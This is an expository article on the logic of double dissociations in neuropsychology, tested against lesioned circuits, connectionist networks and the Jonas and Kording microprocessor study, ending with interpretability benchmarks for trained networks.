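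The assumption that losing working tissue never improves performance does not always hold in a brain. Sprague's cats turned towards objects again after he damaged a second structure. Something similar may happen in people. *Neuroplasticity and the logic of cognitive neuropsychology* (Fischer-Baum and Campana, 2017) cites an experiment on patients who had lost language after a stroke. Disrupting areas on the undamaged side of the brain with magnetic pulses improved the patients' speech.

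### Caramazza's assumption

The inference from patients to healthy people also depends on Caramazza's transparency assumption, that damage changes a patient's cognitive system only locally. Cognitive neuropsychologists draw diagrams in which boxes stand for processes and arrows for the connections between them. In Max Coltheart's version of the assumption, damage can impair or delete a box or an arrow but cannot add a new one.

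K.F.'s normal learning counts against the old model of memory only if he learned by a route that healthy people also have. If his brain had built a new route after the injury, everyone else's memories might still pass through the short-term store. Caramazza does allow for patients who merely find a new use for old parts. For example, someone who can no longer recognise letters by sight may identify them by tracing them with a finger, using a sense of movement that was there before the injury.

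A double dissociation combines evidence from two people, so it also requires that both had the same kind of cognitive system before their injuries. Caramazza assumed this too, but he opposed averaging patients' scores because their injuries might differ. The average of J.J. and P.S. is 65 per cent for animals and 51 per cent for everything else, which suggests a moderate, general difficulty with naming that neither man had.

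Caramazza himself wrote in 1984 that studying patients would be irrelevant to understanding normal cognition if transparency were false and the surviving components reorganised themselves to work differently. Fischer-Baum and Campana reply that conclusions drawn from patients have often agreed with evidence from other methods, which would be surprising if the transparency assumption were badly wrong. This agreement is a reason to trust the assumption in general, but it doesn't show that the assumption holds for a particular patient.

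### Which architectures can patients tell apart?

Glymour granted Caramazza's assumptions and asked what an unlimited number of patients could reveal. He treated a cognitive architecture as a network of arrows leading from inputs through hidden modules to outputs. In his model, an injury deletes modules or arrows, and a patient loses an ability if the injury breaks any path the ability needs. The model also assumes that every possible injury eventually occurs in some patient.

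A system that receives heard and written words and produces speech and writing can have four abilities: repeating a word, writing it to dictation, reading it aloud and copying it. Each ability could have its own direct connection from input to output, or all four could pass through a central hub.

If the connections are separate, all sixteen combinations of intact and lost abilities can occur, whereas the hub allows only ten. With the hub, a patient who can repeat and copy words must have both inputs, both outputs and the hub working, and so must also be able to read aloud and take dictation. A single patient who has lost reading aloud but kept the other three abilities would therefore refute the hub.

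A double dissociation may not show whether heard and written words reach speech through a shared hub or through separate connections. If there is a hub, a patient whose connection from hearing to the hub is cut can read words aloud but not repeat them, and a patient whose connection from vision to the hub is cut can repeat words but not read them aloud. Separate connections allow the same two results. Glymour agreed with Caramazza that what matters is which combinations of intact and lost abilities occur, not whether they count as single or double dissociations.

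A researcher can then choose an architecture that allows every combination seen so far and as few others as possible. For many sets of candidates, this rule eventually leads to the right architecture, but the researcher can never be sure of having reached it, because the next patient may show a new combination. No patient could reveal some differences between architectures, such as whether there is one hub or two in a row.

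All this assumes that damage deletes a module outright. Glymour then allowed partial damage, as in Shallice's resource artefact. If reading aloud demands more of the hub than the other abilities do, slight damage to the hub will remove only reading aloud. A model with a hub therefore predicts the patient who would have refuted it if damage always deleted whole modules. Under these conditions, Glymour called identifying modules from patterns of loss "hopeless" unless researchers already know which abilities make the greatest demands on each module.

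He did not think cognitive neuropsychology was futile, and recommended that its practitioners argue about those demands. This is difficult because testing healthy people under time pressure can show which task is harder overall, but not how much of the difficulty falls on any one module. Davies asks only that patients' results make some theories more probable than others.

### Processes and places

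Teuber's definition of double dissociation required the two patients to have lesions in different places, because he wanted to know where functions are located. Cognitive neuropsychologists later dropped that condition, because they wanted to know which processes make up the mind. As a result, people now use the term to argue either that two tasks rely on distinct processes or that they rely on distinct places in the brain, though neither conclusion implies the other.

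The scores of J.J. and P.S. rule out a single resource wherever the lesions were, but they don't show which piece of tissue mattered for animals. Both men had their main damage in the left temporal lobe, further forward in P.S., and smaller injuries elsewhere. Two processes might even depend on different cells mixed together in the same small area.

Different places can also carry out the same process. Shallice described two patients with small blind patches in different parts of the visual field. One sees perfectly at 9 degrees from the centre of gaze but not at 15, and the other shows the reverse. The patients form a perfect double dissociation, and their injuries are in different places, but the cells for the two positions do the same work on different parts of the scene. Chater and Ganis give the example of an athlete's blisters. Blisters in one place on the hand prevent javelin throwing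 but not rope climbing, and blisters slightly to one side do the opposite, although both activities use the whole hand and arm.

Recovery after brain damage can undermine a conclusion about where a process happens without undermining a conclusion about the process itself. Fischer-Baum and Campana discuss an area at the lower back of the left hemisphere that responds strongly to written words. After damage to it, some patients who can still read show unusual activity in the matching area on the right. If the right side has taken over the same process, Caramazza's assumption still holds, because the patient's mind contains nothing new. But a researcher who sees that the patient can read may wrongly conclude that the left area did not carry out this process before the damage.

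The activity on the right might instead belong to a weaker reading route that everyone has but healthy readers hardly use. A second stroke can show whether the undamaged side was supporting a recovered ability. Fischer-Baum and Campana cite patients with language disorders who lost much of the language ability they had regained when a later stroke struck that side. These cases show that the patients depended on that side after the first stroke, but not whether it had played the same role before.

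## Known systems in which a double dissociation misleads

Neuropsychologists have no wiring plan of the mind to check their diagrams against, so Chater and Ganis tried the method on a circuit whose wiring they knew completely. They took a flip-flop, which stores a single bit in a computer's memory registers, and damaged it in thirty ways. They found a clear double dissociation between its two tasks, but the diagram a neuropsychologist would draw from the results looks nothing like the circuit.

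### A circuit that repeats or holds

The flip-flop has an input, a control line and an output, each carrying either 0 or 1. While the control is on, the circuit repeats, meaning the output copies the input. When the control goes off, the circuit holds, and the output keeps its last value even if the input changes.

Seven logic gates do this. An AND gate outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one of them is, and a NOT gate turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0. With descriptive names in place of numbers, the circuit looks like this:

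- The set gate is an AND gate. It receives the input and the control, so it outputs 1 when the circuit should take in a 1.
- The reset gate is an AND gate that receives the control and, through a NOT gate, the reversed input. It outputs 1 when the circuit should take in a 0.
- The output unit is an OR gate followed by a NOT gate. It receives the reset gate's signal and the partner unit's signal, and it produces the circuit's output.
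- The partner unit is also an OR gate followed by a NOT gate. It receives the set gate's signal and the circuit's output.

In symbols:

output = NOT (reset OR partner)

partner = NOT (set OR output)

| Control | Input | Set | Reset | Partner | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| on | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| off | either | 0 | 0 | opposite of output | unchanged |

With the control off, the memory is a loop in which the output unit and the partner unit reverse each other's signal. If the output is 1, the partner is 0, which keeps the output at 1.

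### Thirty lesions and the wrong diagram

Chater and Ganis cut each wire in turn, so that the next gate received 0. They damaged each AND and OR gate in four ways: its output could stick at 0, stick at 1, copy its first input, or copy its second. A damaged NOT gate passed its input on unchanged.

| Lesions | Repeating | Holding |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | lost | intact |
| 9 | intact | lost |
| 16 | lost | lost |

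A neuropsychologist who saw only these results would probably draw a diagram in which a decision box sends the input to either a repeating module or a holding module. On that diagram, five lesions hit the repeating module, nine hit the holding module, and sixteen hit the decision box or both modules. In the nine cases where only holding failed, the output stuck at 0 four times and at 1 five times, which seems to suggest that the holding module has a separate store for each digit.

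The circuit contains no such modules, and both tasks use all seven gates. To hold a digit, the circuit must first take it in through the set and reset gates, as it does when repeating. The output unit and its partner then produce the output in both tasks. The wire that carries the output back to the partner unit is the only part needed for holding but not for repeating, because the set and reset gates override its signal during repetition.

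At a coarser level, the circuit has one stage that lets the input in or keeps it out, and a later stage that stores what got through. Every digit passes through both stages in both tasks. The neuropsychologist would expect damage to either stage to spoil both tasks, and so would reject this description. Chater and Ganis point out that the double dissociation therefore counts against the description closest to the truth.

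In *How Much Can We Learn from Double Dissociations?*, Chater later gave an everyday example of two tasks that share almost everything. One person is allergic to prawns but can eat peanuts, and the reverse is true of another. Nobody concludes that people have separate digestive systems for prawns and peanuts. Some small chemical step must differ between the two foods, just as one wire in the flip-flop matters only to holding, but the double dissociation does not show how small the difference is.

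### Three ways to damage one gate

Lesions of the reset gate alone can produce all three patterns in the table.

If the reset gate sticks at 0, the circuit can no longer do repetition. If the output starts at 0, the first 1 in the input switches on the set gate, and the output correctly becomes 1. The reset gate should clear the memory at the next 0 but doesn't, so the loop keeps the output at 1 from then on. The circuit can still do holding, because it takes in a 1 as usual, and to take in a 0 it only has to stay as it is.

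If the reset gate passes on the reversed input regardless of the control, the circuit can no longer do holding. After the circuit has taken in a 1 and the control has gone off, the next 0 in the input, which should have no effect, reaches the reset gate as a 1 and erases the memory. Repetition is unaffected because the control is on throughout.

If the reset gate ignores the input and passes on the control, the circuit loses both abilities. The gate then forces the output to 0 whenever the control is on, which is throughout repetition and at the moment when the circuit should take in a 1 to hold. Chater and Ganis record an output stuck at 0 in both tasks.

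Each of these lesions leaves the gate giving the right answer for three of its four input combinations, so by that measure they are equally severe. The proof that a crossover rules out a single resource treats damage as a reduction in one quantity, but the reset gate can fail in several ways that don't lie on one scale. Two lesions of the same part can therefore produce a crossover. The modest conclusion that the system has at least two parts, on which the tasks rely unequally, holds only if each part can fail in just one way.

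The results also depend on what is in the memory when the test starts. With the gate stuck at 0, the circuit keeps its ability to hold a value only because the output starts at 0. If an earlier trial had left a 1 in the memory, the circuit could not have taken in a 0, and the experimenter would have recorded both abilities as lost.

One lesion produced behaviour that could not be attributed to either module. When the NOT gate in the output unit stopped reversing its signal, the circuit turned every 1 into a 0 and every 0 into a 1 during repetition. When it should have been holding a digit, the output flipped endlessly between 0 and 1. Like the howl of Gregory's radio, this behaviour comes from the remaining parts interacting in a new way.

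### Loops and spirals

In a brain, unlike a flip-flop, no single neuron matters much. Some early network models had produced double dissociations, but only because particular units happened to be crucial to particular memories. Shallice therefore set two conditions for a convincing counterexample. Each neuron should have little influence on the output before the damage, and producing the dissociation should not require an elaborate rule for choosing which neurons to damage.

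Ganis and Chater (1991), in *Can Double Dissociation Uncover the Modularity of Cognitive Processes?*, designed a network to meet both conditions. It computes a series of numbers by the rule

next = λ × current × (1 − previous)

and draws a figure by plotting each number against the one before it. If λ is below 2 the figure is a spiral, and if λ is above 2 it is a loop. Large groups of units share the computation, and each unit has the same small influence as the others in its group. The network draws spirals with λ set to 1.95 and loops with λ set to 2.05.

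Removing connections in effect multiplies λ by some factor. The factor is below 1 if most of the lost connections were excitatory, and it can be above 1 if most were inhibitory:

| Factor | Set to draw a spiral | Set to draw a loop |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (intact) | 1.95, spiral | 2.05, loop |
| 0.95 | 1.85, spiral | 1.95, spiral |
| 1.05 | 2.05, loop | 2.15, loop |

One damaged network can draw only spirals and the other only loops, although each task uses the whole network. Dunn and Kirsner had described the general case, in which strengthening a single process helps one task and hurts the other.

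Ganis and Chater admit that one such network doesn't show that brain-like networks commonly behave this way. They also suggest testing whether healthy people can do the two tasks at the same time. Their network cannot draw both figures at once, so if people can do both tasks at once, a system of this type probably isn't responsible for both. Finding that people can't would show little, because nobody can draw a loop and a spiral with the same hand at once, however the brain is organised.

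### Plaut's reading network

The brain-damaged patient P.W. could read 67 per cent of concrete words but only 13 per cent of abstract ones. Another patient, C.A.V., read 55 per cent of abstract words and 36 per cent of concrete ones. Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, reproduced this contrast in a network that had no separate module for either kind of word.

Plaut and Shallice (1991), in *Effects of Word Abstractness in a Connectionist Model of Deep Dyslexia*, describe the design. The network reads forty short words, in pairs such as "tart" and "tact" that differ by one letter. It has these layers:

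- 32 units represent the letters.
- 10 intermediate units connect the letters to the meanings.
- 98 units represent features of meaning, such as being alive.
- 10 clean-up units exchange signals with the meaning units and pull a rough first guess towards the exact meaning.
- 10 more intermediate units, 61 units for speech sounds and another 10 clean-up units turn the meaning into a pronunciation.

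Concrete words had 18.2 features of meaning on average and abstract words had 4.7. After training, the network could read all forty words. Plaut and Shallice then removed a share of the connections, chosen at random, from one pathway at a time. They repeated each lesion fifty times with different connections.

Davies reports that in Plaut's paper, removing 20 per cent of the connections from the letter units to the intermediate units, which lie on the direct pathway from letters to meanings, hurt performance on abstract words more than on concrete words. Removing 70 per cent of the connections from the meaning units to the clean-up units had the opposite effect.

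Plaut and Shallice attribute the difference to how many features a word has. Concrete words have many, so the clean-up units can often correct a poor guess from a damaged direct pathway. Abstract words have fewer, so they get less help from the clean-up units and depend more on the direct pathway. When the clean-up pathway is badly damaged, the network can still read many abstract words through the direct pathway alone, but it has trouble with most concrete words. Plaut and Shallice concede that this contrast comes from the difference in feature numbers they built into the model, but nobody could simply have predicted the opposite deficits from that difference.

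The lesions to Plaut's network did reveal two pathways with different jobs, so the only mistake would be to call one the store for abstract words and the other the store for concrete words. A more serious problem is that, according to Malharin and Magnuson (2023), in *Double dissociations emerge in a “flat” attractor network*, random damage to either pathway could produce either deficit. Two patients might then show opposite patterns because they had lost different connections within the same pathway.

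Malharin and Magnuson repeated the test in a simpler network, which maps the sound of a word directly onto units for its meaning. They trained ten networks, made ten copies of each, and removed between 10 and 80 per cent of the connections from sound to meaning. Double dissociations appeared at every level of damage. Damage to the connections among the meaning units impaired only concrete words, so the location of the damage still mattered. But the vocabulary had only twenty abstract words, so each word counted for five percentage points of that group's score.

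### Opposite patients by chance

*Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* (Juola and Plunkett, 1998) describes a network with only one pathway, from 130 input units through 200 hidden units to 160 output units. The network learned to turn the sound of a noun into its plural and the sound of a verb into its past tense for 3,226 words, including 26 irregular nouns and 122 irregular verbs.

Juola and Plunkett damaged the same trained network 1,065 times, each time removing a different random 3 per cent of its connections. Although all the lesions were the same size, the scores formed a lopsided bell curve. Most lesions did moderate harm, a few did very little and a few were devastating. Scores for different kinds of word were only partly correlated, so some lesions spared irregular nouns and ruined regular verbs, while others did the reverse. Juola and Plunkett regard such pairs as the expected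 extremes of the curve. They add that a neurologist sees many patients with head injuries and writes up the striking ones, which are the most likely to be extremes.

The experiment has weaknesses. The undamaged network got only 20 of the 26 irregular nouns right, so one extra error lowered that score by 5 per cent of its normal level. Juola and Plunkett also chose the stage of training at which the network made the most errors, because they expected it to be most sensitive to damage then. In the comparison that has mattered most to linguists, between regular and irregular verbs, hardly any lesion destroyed the network's performance on regular verbs and spared its performance on irregular ones.

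Plunkett and Bandelow measured that imbalance in 2006 by making 13,720 random lesions in a similar network. They counted a group of words as spared if its score stayed at 95 per cent of normal or higher, and as impaired if it fell to 50 per cent or lower. Davies reports that, by that standard, 126 lesions spared regular verbs and impaired irregular ones, while only one did the opposite.

### Do the effects disappear in larger networks?

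In *Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks* (1993), Nick Chater, who co-wrote the flip-flop study, and John Bullinaria came to think that true double dissociations in fully distributed networks, where every unit contributes a little to every answer, result from making the network too small.

Bullinaria's *Connectionist Neuropsychology* reviews tests in which networks learned a large set of regular items, which followed a consistent rule, and a small set of irregular items with random answers. Bullinaria and Chater then removed hidden units, removed connections, shrank all the connection weights or added noise to them. In small networks, the damage could impair either set more than the other. In larger networks, the apparent double dissociations disappeared, leaving a single dissociation in which the irregular items failed first. The regular items withstood more damage because practice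 on one of them during training also improves the others.

Network size matters because an output unit adds up the signals that reach it, and in a small network a single signal can be larger than the total. If a total of 5 consists of +20 from one hidden unit and −15 from another, losing one of them changes the total to −15 or +20, so each unit is in effect a module of its own. If the total consists of a hundred signals of about 0.05, losing a few makes little difference. Bullinaria compared each signal with the total in networks trained on the same items. Many single signals were larger than the total they contributed to in networks with 30 hidden units, but very few were in networks with 100. He concludes that a modeller may need tens or even hundreds of times as many hidden units as the task strictly requires.

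Bullinaria sees no conflict with Plaut's finding that damage to different pathways produces opposite deficits. He argues that the two pathways contribute unequally to the two kinds of word, and that the only disagreement is over whether to call them modules, a word he would rather drop. This explains Plaut's main result but not the finding that damage within one pathway can produce either deficit. The network's small size is a plausible explanation for that finding, since each hidden layer had only ten units. Size is a less obvious explanation for Juola and Plunkett's network, which had 200 hidden units, although it also had thousands of words to learn.

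Bullinaria later found an exception in a network with 100 hidden units. When he trained it on the irregular items about thirty times as often as on the regular ones, light damage mostly destroyed regular items and heavy damage mostly destroyed irregular ones. Removing hidden units and removing connections also took effect at different rates, so he could produce a proper crossover by choosing the right amount of each. This takes careful balancing, but he notes that English has a similar balance, because irregular words tend to die out or become regular unless people use them often.

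### An inference to the best explanation

Davies accepts all these counterexamples but denies that they harm cognitive neuropsychology. They would be fatal if researchers had claimed that a double dissociation logically implies separate modules. Davies argues that researchers were looking for the best explanation of the evidence, as other scientists do. When they used box-and-arrow diagrams, they often had only one serious candidate, because only a diagram with a separate box for each task could explain the dissociation. Network models provide other possible explanations.

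Chater suggests that a double dissociation could also come from a difference in back-up strategies. A healthy person uses the legs and the right hand both to pick fruit and to write on a blackboard. Someone with an injured right hand can still pick fruit with the left but can't write properly, while someone with injured legs can write from a chair but can't reach the fruit, so the double dissociation comes entirely from what each person can do instead.

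Davies uses Bayes' theorem to compare candidates. For a theory with two routes and a theory with one:

odds after the evidence = odds before × (probability of the evidence given two routes / probability given one route)

He estimates from Plunkett and Bandelow's lesions that the probability of a double dissociation given one route is about 1.3 in a million. This matches the chance that two lesions picked at random form an opposite pair, 2 × (126 / 13,720) × (1 / 13,720). If a network with two routes produced such pairs ten times as often (a made-up figure), finding one would multiply the odds in favour of two routes by ten. If other evidence had already made a single route fifty times more probable than two, a single route would still be five times more probable after the finding.

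The figure of 1.3 in a million is too low for the way researchers find their cases, because they look through many patients and report the unusual ones rather than picking two at random. At Plunkett and Bandelow's rates, a search through 10,000 patients would have about an even chance of finding at least one case of the rare pattern, along with about ninety of the common one. The rate for the rare pattern is very rough, because it is based on one lesion. Because a large search has a fair chance of finding an opposite pair, the existence of one is weaker evidence than the numbers of patients with each pattern. Plunkett and Bandelow point out that a theory with two separate routes gives no particular reason to expect 126 cases of one pattern for every case of the other.

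Two rival models of reading aloud can both produce the same double dissociation, so the dissociation alone cannot decide between them. Some patients can read invented words such as "slint" but pronounce "pint" to rhyme with "mint", while others can read real words but not invented ones. Max Coltheart's model explains this with one route that looks up whole words and another that applies spelling rules. A model by David Plaut and others also has two routes, but one passes through meaning and the other, direct route can learn irregular words as well as regular ones. Plaut's model explains why patients who lose word meanings often misread irregular words. But some such patients read irregular words perfectly, and the model's defenders have to say that these patients relied less on meaning before their injury, which Coltheart calls circular.

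Davies's defence works for researchers who compare explicit models in this way, but not for those who infer two separate components directly from two patients. The flip-flop shows that this inference can fail even in a system made entirely of distinct parts. Chater agrees that patients can provide strong evidence, and that even a single dissociation is informative if a whole class of models cannot reproduce it.

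The locations of lesions can narrow the candidates further. Suppose patients who have trouble with abstract words consistently have damage in one area, and patients who have trouble with concrete words consistently have damage in another. Random damage to a uniform network would not explain this pattern, but either Plaut's two pathways or a separate module for each kind of word would. Cases in which one area was completely destroyed would distinguish these two explanations. Without its direct pathway, Plaut's network could not read any words, whereas a patient who had lost only a module for abstract words could still read concrete ones.

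## The study that lesioned a microprocessor

Chater and Ganis damaged a circuit that stores a single bit. The computer scientist Eric Jonas and the neuroscientist Konrad Kording did the same to a complete microprocessor as it started up video games. They posted their paper, *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, in 2016 and published it in 2017. The idea came from a different essay about a radio than the one by Gregory.

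### Lazebnik's broken radio

Yuri Lazebnik, who studied how cells die, wrote *Can a biologist fix a radio?* (2002) because his field seemed to understand less as it collected more facts. A mathematics teacher had advised him to test a method on a problem with a known solution. So he imagined biologists trying to repair an old transistor radio, knowing only that it was supposed to play music.

Lazebnik's biologists remove parts one at a time, or shoot metal particles at identical radios and look for the damage that stopped the music. One laboratory finds that the radio needs a long metal object and names it the Most Important Component. Another finds radios that play without it but need a piece of graphite, which it names the Really Important Component. The laboratories argue until someone discovers a switch that determines which component a radio needs.

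The metal object and the graphite are presumably aerials for different wavebands. Each camp is right about the radios it tested, but wrongly assumes that a part needed at one setting of the switch is needed at every setting.

Lazebnik doubted that even a full catalogue of parts, connections and effects of removal would be enough to repair the radio. The catalogue would help the biologists replace a burnt-out part, but a part that is out of tune looks normal and has normal connections. An engineer could find it with a circuit diagram that gives the value of every component, and Lazebnik wanted biologists to develop a similarly exact language.

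### Lesioning every transistor

Jonas and Kording could carry out a real experiment because a team of enthusiasts, Visual6502, had already copied their chip, the MOS 6502, into software. The chip ran the Apple I, and an almost identical version ran Atari's games console. The team dissolved the chip's casing in hot sulphuric acid, photographed the silicon through a microscope and worked out every connection. They found 3,510 transistors that act as switches and another 1,018 that act as pull-ups. A pull-up holds a wire at 1 unless a switch connects that wire to ground, which makes it 0.

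The simulation tracks the voltage on every wire. It ran too slowly for anyone to play a game for long, so Jonas and Kording ran only the start of each game. Their three "behaviours" were Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall. They lesioned one transistor, started each game, and counted that behaviour as lost if the first picture never appeared. They then repaired the transistor and lesioned the next.

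| Games lost | Transistors | Share of the 3,510 |
|---|---|---|
| none | 1,565 | 44.6% |
| all three | 1,560 | 44.4% |
| two | 200 | 5.7% |
| one | 186 | 5.3% |

(The counts add up to 3,511, so one of them must be too high by one.)

Each lesion in the study forced a transistor's input to 1, so that the switch stayed on. The paper describes this as removing the transistor, but removal would be more like leaving the switch off, and the effects can differ. In one common type of gate, either of two switches can connect the output to ground. A switch stuck on keeps the output at 0, while a switch stuck off only makes the gate ignore one of its inputs. The 1,565 harmless lesions therefore don't show that the chip could work without those transistors.

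### Why there is no Donkey Kong transistor

If removing one transistor stops only Donkey Kong and removing another stops only Space Invaders, the two lesions form a perfect double dissociation. In the preprint of *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording wrote that one might conclude such transistors are "uniquely responsible" for a game. The published version has "uniquely necessary", which is easier to defend because the game does fail to start without a working transistor there. Both versions call the finding "grossly misleading", because the transistors perform simple operations, such as adding binary digits, that any program can use.

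The chip went on sale in 1975, before any of the three games existed. Each game is a list of instructions stored in a cartridge, which the chip fetches and carries out one at a time. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) explains the game-specific lesions by pointing out that one program happens to use a general operation that another does not.

Jonas and Kording did not trace any of the 186 transistors to the instruction that failed, but a small circuit on the chip shows how losing one transistor could make an instruction fail. The 6502 stores numbers in eight bits. When a program uses the top bit as a sign, the largest number is 127, so 100 + 100 comes out as −56. The chip marks such an error by setting a single bit, the overflow flag, to 1.

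Ken Shirriff describes the circuit in *The 6502 CPU's overflow flag explained at the silicon level* (2013). It ends in a wire that carries the opposite of the flag. A pull-up holds the wire at 1, meaning no overflow. According to Shirriff, one switch can connect the wire to ground by itself, and two others can do so together. Suppose an experimenter forces the first switch on:

1. The wire is now always 0, so the flag becomes 1 after every addition, even 3 + 5.
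2. The wrong flag has no effect until a program consults it. As SnesLab's *V Flag* explains, two instructions do this, and each uses the flag to decide whether to jump to another part of the program.
3. Suppose that, of the three games, only Donkey Kong uses one of these instructions while starting. It adds 3 and 5, and should then jump to the code that draws the screen if there was no overflow.
4. On the damaged chip it doesn't jump. It runs into code meant for handling an overflow and never draws a picture.
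5. The other two games start normally, and the experimenter records a Donkey Kong transistor.

If a programmer rewrote those few lines of Donkey Kong to check the sum in another way, the transistor would move to the "none" row of the table without any change to the chip. Testing more games could also change its row. Jonas and Kording tried a fourth game, Asteroids, but kept only the three that reliably produced pictures. If they had included Asteroids, some of the 186 transistors might have mattered for two games.

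Even code that does something unique to one game uses general operations. In Pitfall, each room has a number that determines its ladders, logs and crocodiles, and the program calculates the next room's number from the current one (Trenholme, 2013). To get from the first room, number 196, to the one on its left, number 226, it shifts the number's bits sideways several times and compares them with the original bits. Any other game could use the same shifts and comparisons. Only their order is specific to Pitfall, and it is stored in the cartridge.

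### The other methods, and what would count as understanding

Jonas and Kording tried six other kinds of analysis from neuroscience, with similar results. Sorting transistors by their connections identified some real groups, including one that controls three of the chip's registers (small stores for one number each), but did not show how the processor works. Some transistors switched on more often at particular screen brightnesses, although none of the five the paper displays had a direct role in setting brightness. Pairs of transistors were almost uncorrelated, yet a model that treated all transistors as independent predicted their joint activity badly. Averaging activity over regions of the chip produced brain-like rhythms that were by-products of the computation. A statistical test of which regions influence each other found some true connections but missed others, such as the influence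 of the accumulator, one of the registers, on the other regions. Finally, reducing the activity of all 3,510 transistors to six patterns revealed the chip's clock and the signal for reading or writing memory, which are real but explain little.

These verdicts depend on a standard for understanding, which Jonas and Kording take from what engineering students learn about processors. The processor fetches an instruction, decodes it, and then changes a stored number or communicates with the outside. Its arithmetic unit does sums using adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. Someone who understands the chip can say, at each of these levels, how a part's outputs depend on its inputs.

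Jonas and Kording had a perfect simulation from the start, but a simulation does not meet this standard. *A Minimal Intervention Definition of Reverse Engineering a Neural Circuit* (2021) tries to make the difference exact by defining reverse engineering as a faithful summary, tied to the smallest interventions on the system, that is much shorter than a full description. The lesion study produced a long list of results, and nobody could shorten it to "fetch, decode, add" without already knowing about those operations.

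### Larger lesions

One objection is that a transistor is too small a unit. Lesion researchers usually study areas containing millions of neurons, so disabling the whole adder or a whole register would be a fairer comparison.

With these games as the test, larger lesions would probably reveal less. The chip could not start any of the games if it lost either its adder or its instruction decoder. Both would be in the "all three" row, which would show that they matter but not how they differ. The published paper considers disabling an entire graphics chip, which might roughly separate functions, but says that locating a function is only the first step towards understanding it.

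An experimenter who didn't know the design would also have to choose which transistors to group. The chip has about 6.2 million possible pairs and 7.2 billion possible groups of three, and an adder contains many more than three transistors. The wiring can suggest candidates, as it did for the registers, so the experimenter wouldn't have to choose groups at random.

Lesioning a larger unit can also miss an effect that lesioning one of its parts reveals. Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, responded to the chip study by evolving a small network to play Space Invaders. It scored 337 points on average, against 148 for random play. They silenced every neuron and cut every connection, one at a time. Silencing neuron 0, along with all eleven of its connections, did no harm, but cutting only the connection from neuron 0 back to itself did more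 damage than any other single cut.

Neuron 0 represents the action of doing nothing. One input excites it, and the loop back to itself keeps it quiet. Fakhar and Hilgetag found that the network stops acting only when the input remains and the loop is gone:

| Loop | Exciting input | The network |
|---|---|---|
| intact | intact | plays |
| intact | cut | plays |
| cut | intact | does nothing |
| cut | cut | plays |

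As with Sprague's cats, a second lesion undoes the effect of the first. Silencing the whole neuron is harmless because it removes both the loop and the activity that the loop suppressed.

To rank the parts, Fakhar and Hilgetag lesioned them in many combinations and calculated each part's Shapley value, a measure from game theory. It is the average change in performance when a part joins the others, taken over every order in which the parts could be added. Counting play as 1 and inaction as 0, the two connections in the table work out as follows:

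- Adding the loop first changes nothing, and adding it after the input raises performance from 0 to 1. Its value is (0 + 1) / 2 = 0.5.
- Adding the input first lowers performance from 1 to 0, and adding it after the loop changes nothing. Its value is (−1 + 0) / 2 = −0.5.

In the full network, with a sample of 1,000 orders, the loop also had a high positive Shapley value and the input had a negative one. Cutting the input alone had made almost no difference, so single lesions had not revealed its harmful influence. Fakhar and Hilgetag point out that a Shapley value measures how much a part contributes, not what it computes. To work out what the parts computed, they examined the connections and watched the neurons' activity during play.

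### A better test than starting a game

Whether a game starts is a crude measure because it has only two outcomes and misses anything the program does later. If no game rotated a number's bits while starting, a lesion that spoiled only rotation would appear harmless, but Pitfall would later show the wrong room when the player moved to the next one.

A more detailed score does not solve the problem by itself. Fakhar and Hilgetag counted points over whole games, and single lesions still gave misleading results. A test that isolates one operation is more likely to work. Jonas and Kording suggest making the processor do the same arithmetic operation at every step, and agree that lesion results would then be more meaningful.

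Suppose the program only adds pairs of numbers and records the answers. Binary addition works in columns worth 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. If a lesion leaves the answer in the eights column stuck at 0, 1 + 8 and 4 + 5 both give 1, while 1 + 2 still gives 3. Every wrong answer is 8 too low. If a lesion instead loses the carry into that column, 4 + 5 again gives 1, but 1 + 8 is correct because it needs no carry. The experimenter can tell from the pattern of errors which column is damaged and whether the fault is in its answer or in the carry into it.

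This experiment could identify parts of an adder, so the critics are right that better tasks would help. But like the half-adder test, it works only if the experimenter already suspects that the chip adds in binary. Jonas and Kording accept this too, writing that they could have searched for adders if they had known the processor had them.

### Chips, brains and trained networks

Jonas and Kording warn against generalising freely from a processor to a brain. Neurons have far more inputs than transistors, work in parallel and behave partly at random. Brains also evolved and can reorganise after damage.

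Most of these differences make lesions harder to interpret in a brain. In the simulation, the undamaged transistors keep the same wiring and rules, and no other part adapts to replace the missing one. If single lesions are misleading even under those conditions, they are unlikely to be more reliable in a brain that reorganises after damage.

Brains differ from the 6502 in one way that favours the neuroscientist. Engineers built the chip to run any program, so it had no part dedicated to Donkey Kong. Evolution and learning could produce brain tissue that specialises in a task important to the animal, such as recognising faces. The chip study can't show how often a selective loss in a brain comes from damage to such tissue.

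Benster suggests in *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?* that lesions may teach us more about brains than about microprocessors, because brains rarely just crash. In one experiment he describes, Nikita Vladimirov and colleagues used a laser to destroy small groups of neurons in young zebrafish. The fish still swam, but differently, and destroying one area thought to be important for swimming made them swim more often. Such results tell us more than a game that fails to start, but an increase in swimming is also the kind of symptom Gregory warned about.

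Benster prefers stimulation. An experimenter could control the inputs of one transistor and record its output, then do the same for a few transistors at a time to discover the gates and eventually the adder. This would work on the chip because its small parts combine neatly into larger ones. Benster admits that nobody knows whether brains are built that way.

*Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks* (Lindsay, 2022) argues for replacing the chip with trained networks, whose units combine many inputs roughly as neurons do. Lindsay also thinks it helps not to know in advance how the system works, because researchers who do may credit a method with a conclusion that came from their own knowledge. This is a fair criticism of the addition experiment above, but it doesn't weaken Jonas and Kording's main result, because they used their knowledge only to reject a false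 conclusion. Lindsay proposes that researchers use the method under test to form a hypothesis, then check it with further experiments on the same network.

Interpretability researchers have built networks whose mechanism is known in advance. *Tracr* (2023) introduced a compiler that turns a short program into a transformer, so researchers can check an explanation of the network against the program. These networks are compiled rather than trained, and according to *InterpBench* (2024) they are too unlike ordinary ones to be a fair test. *InterpBench* provides transformers trained to contain a known circuit, with weights and activity closer to those of ordinary models.

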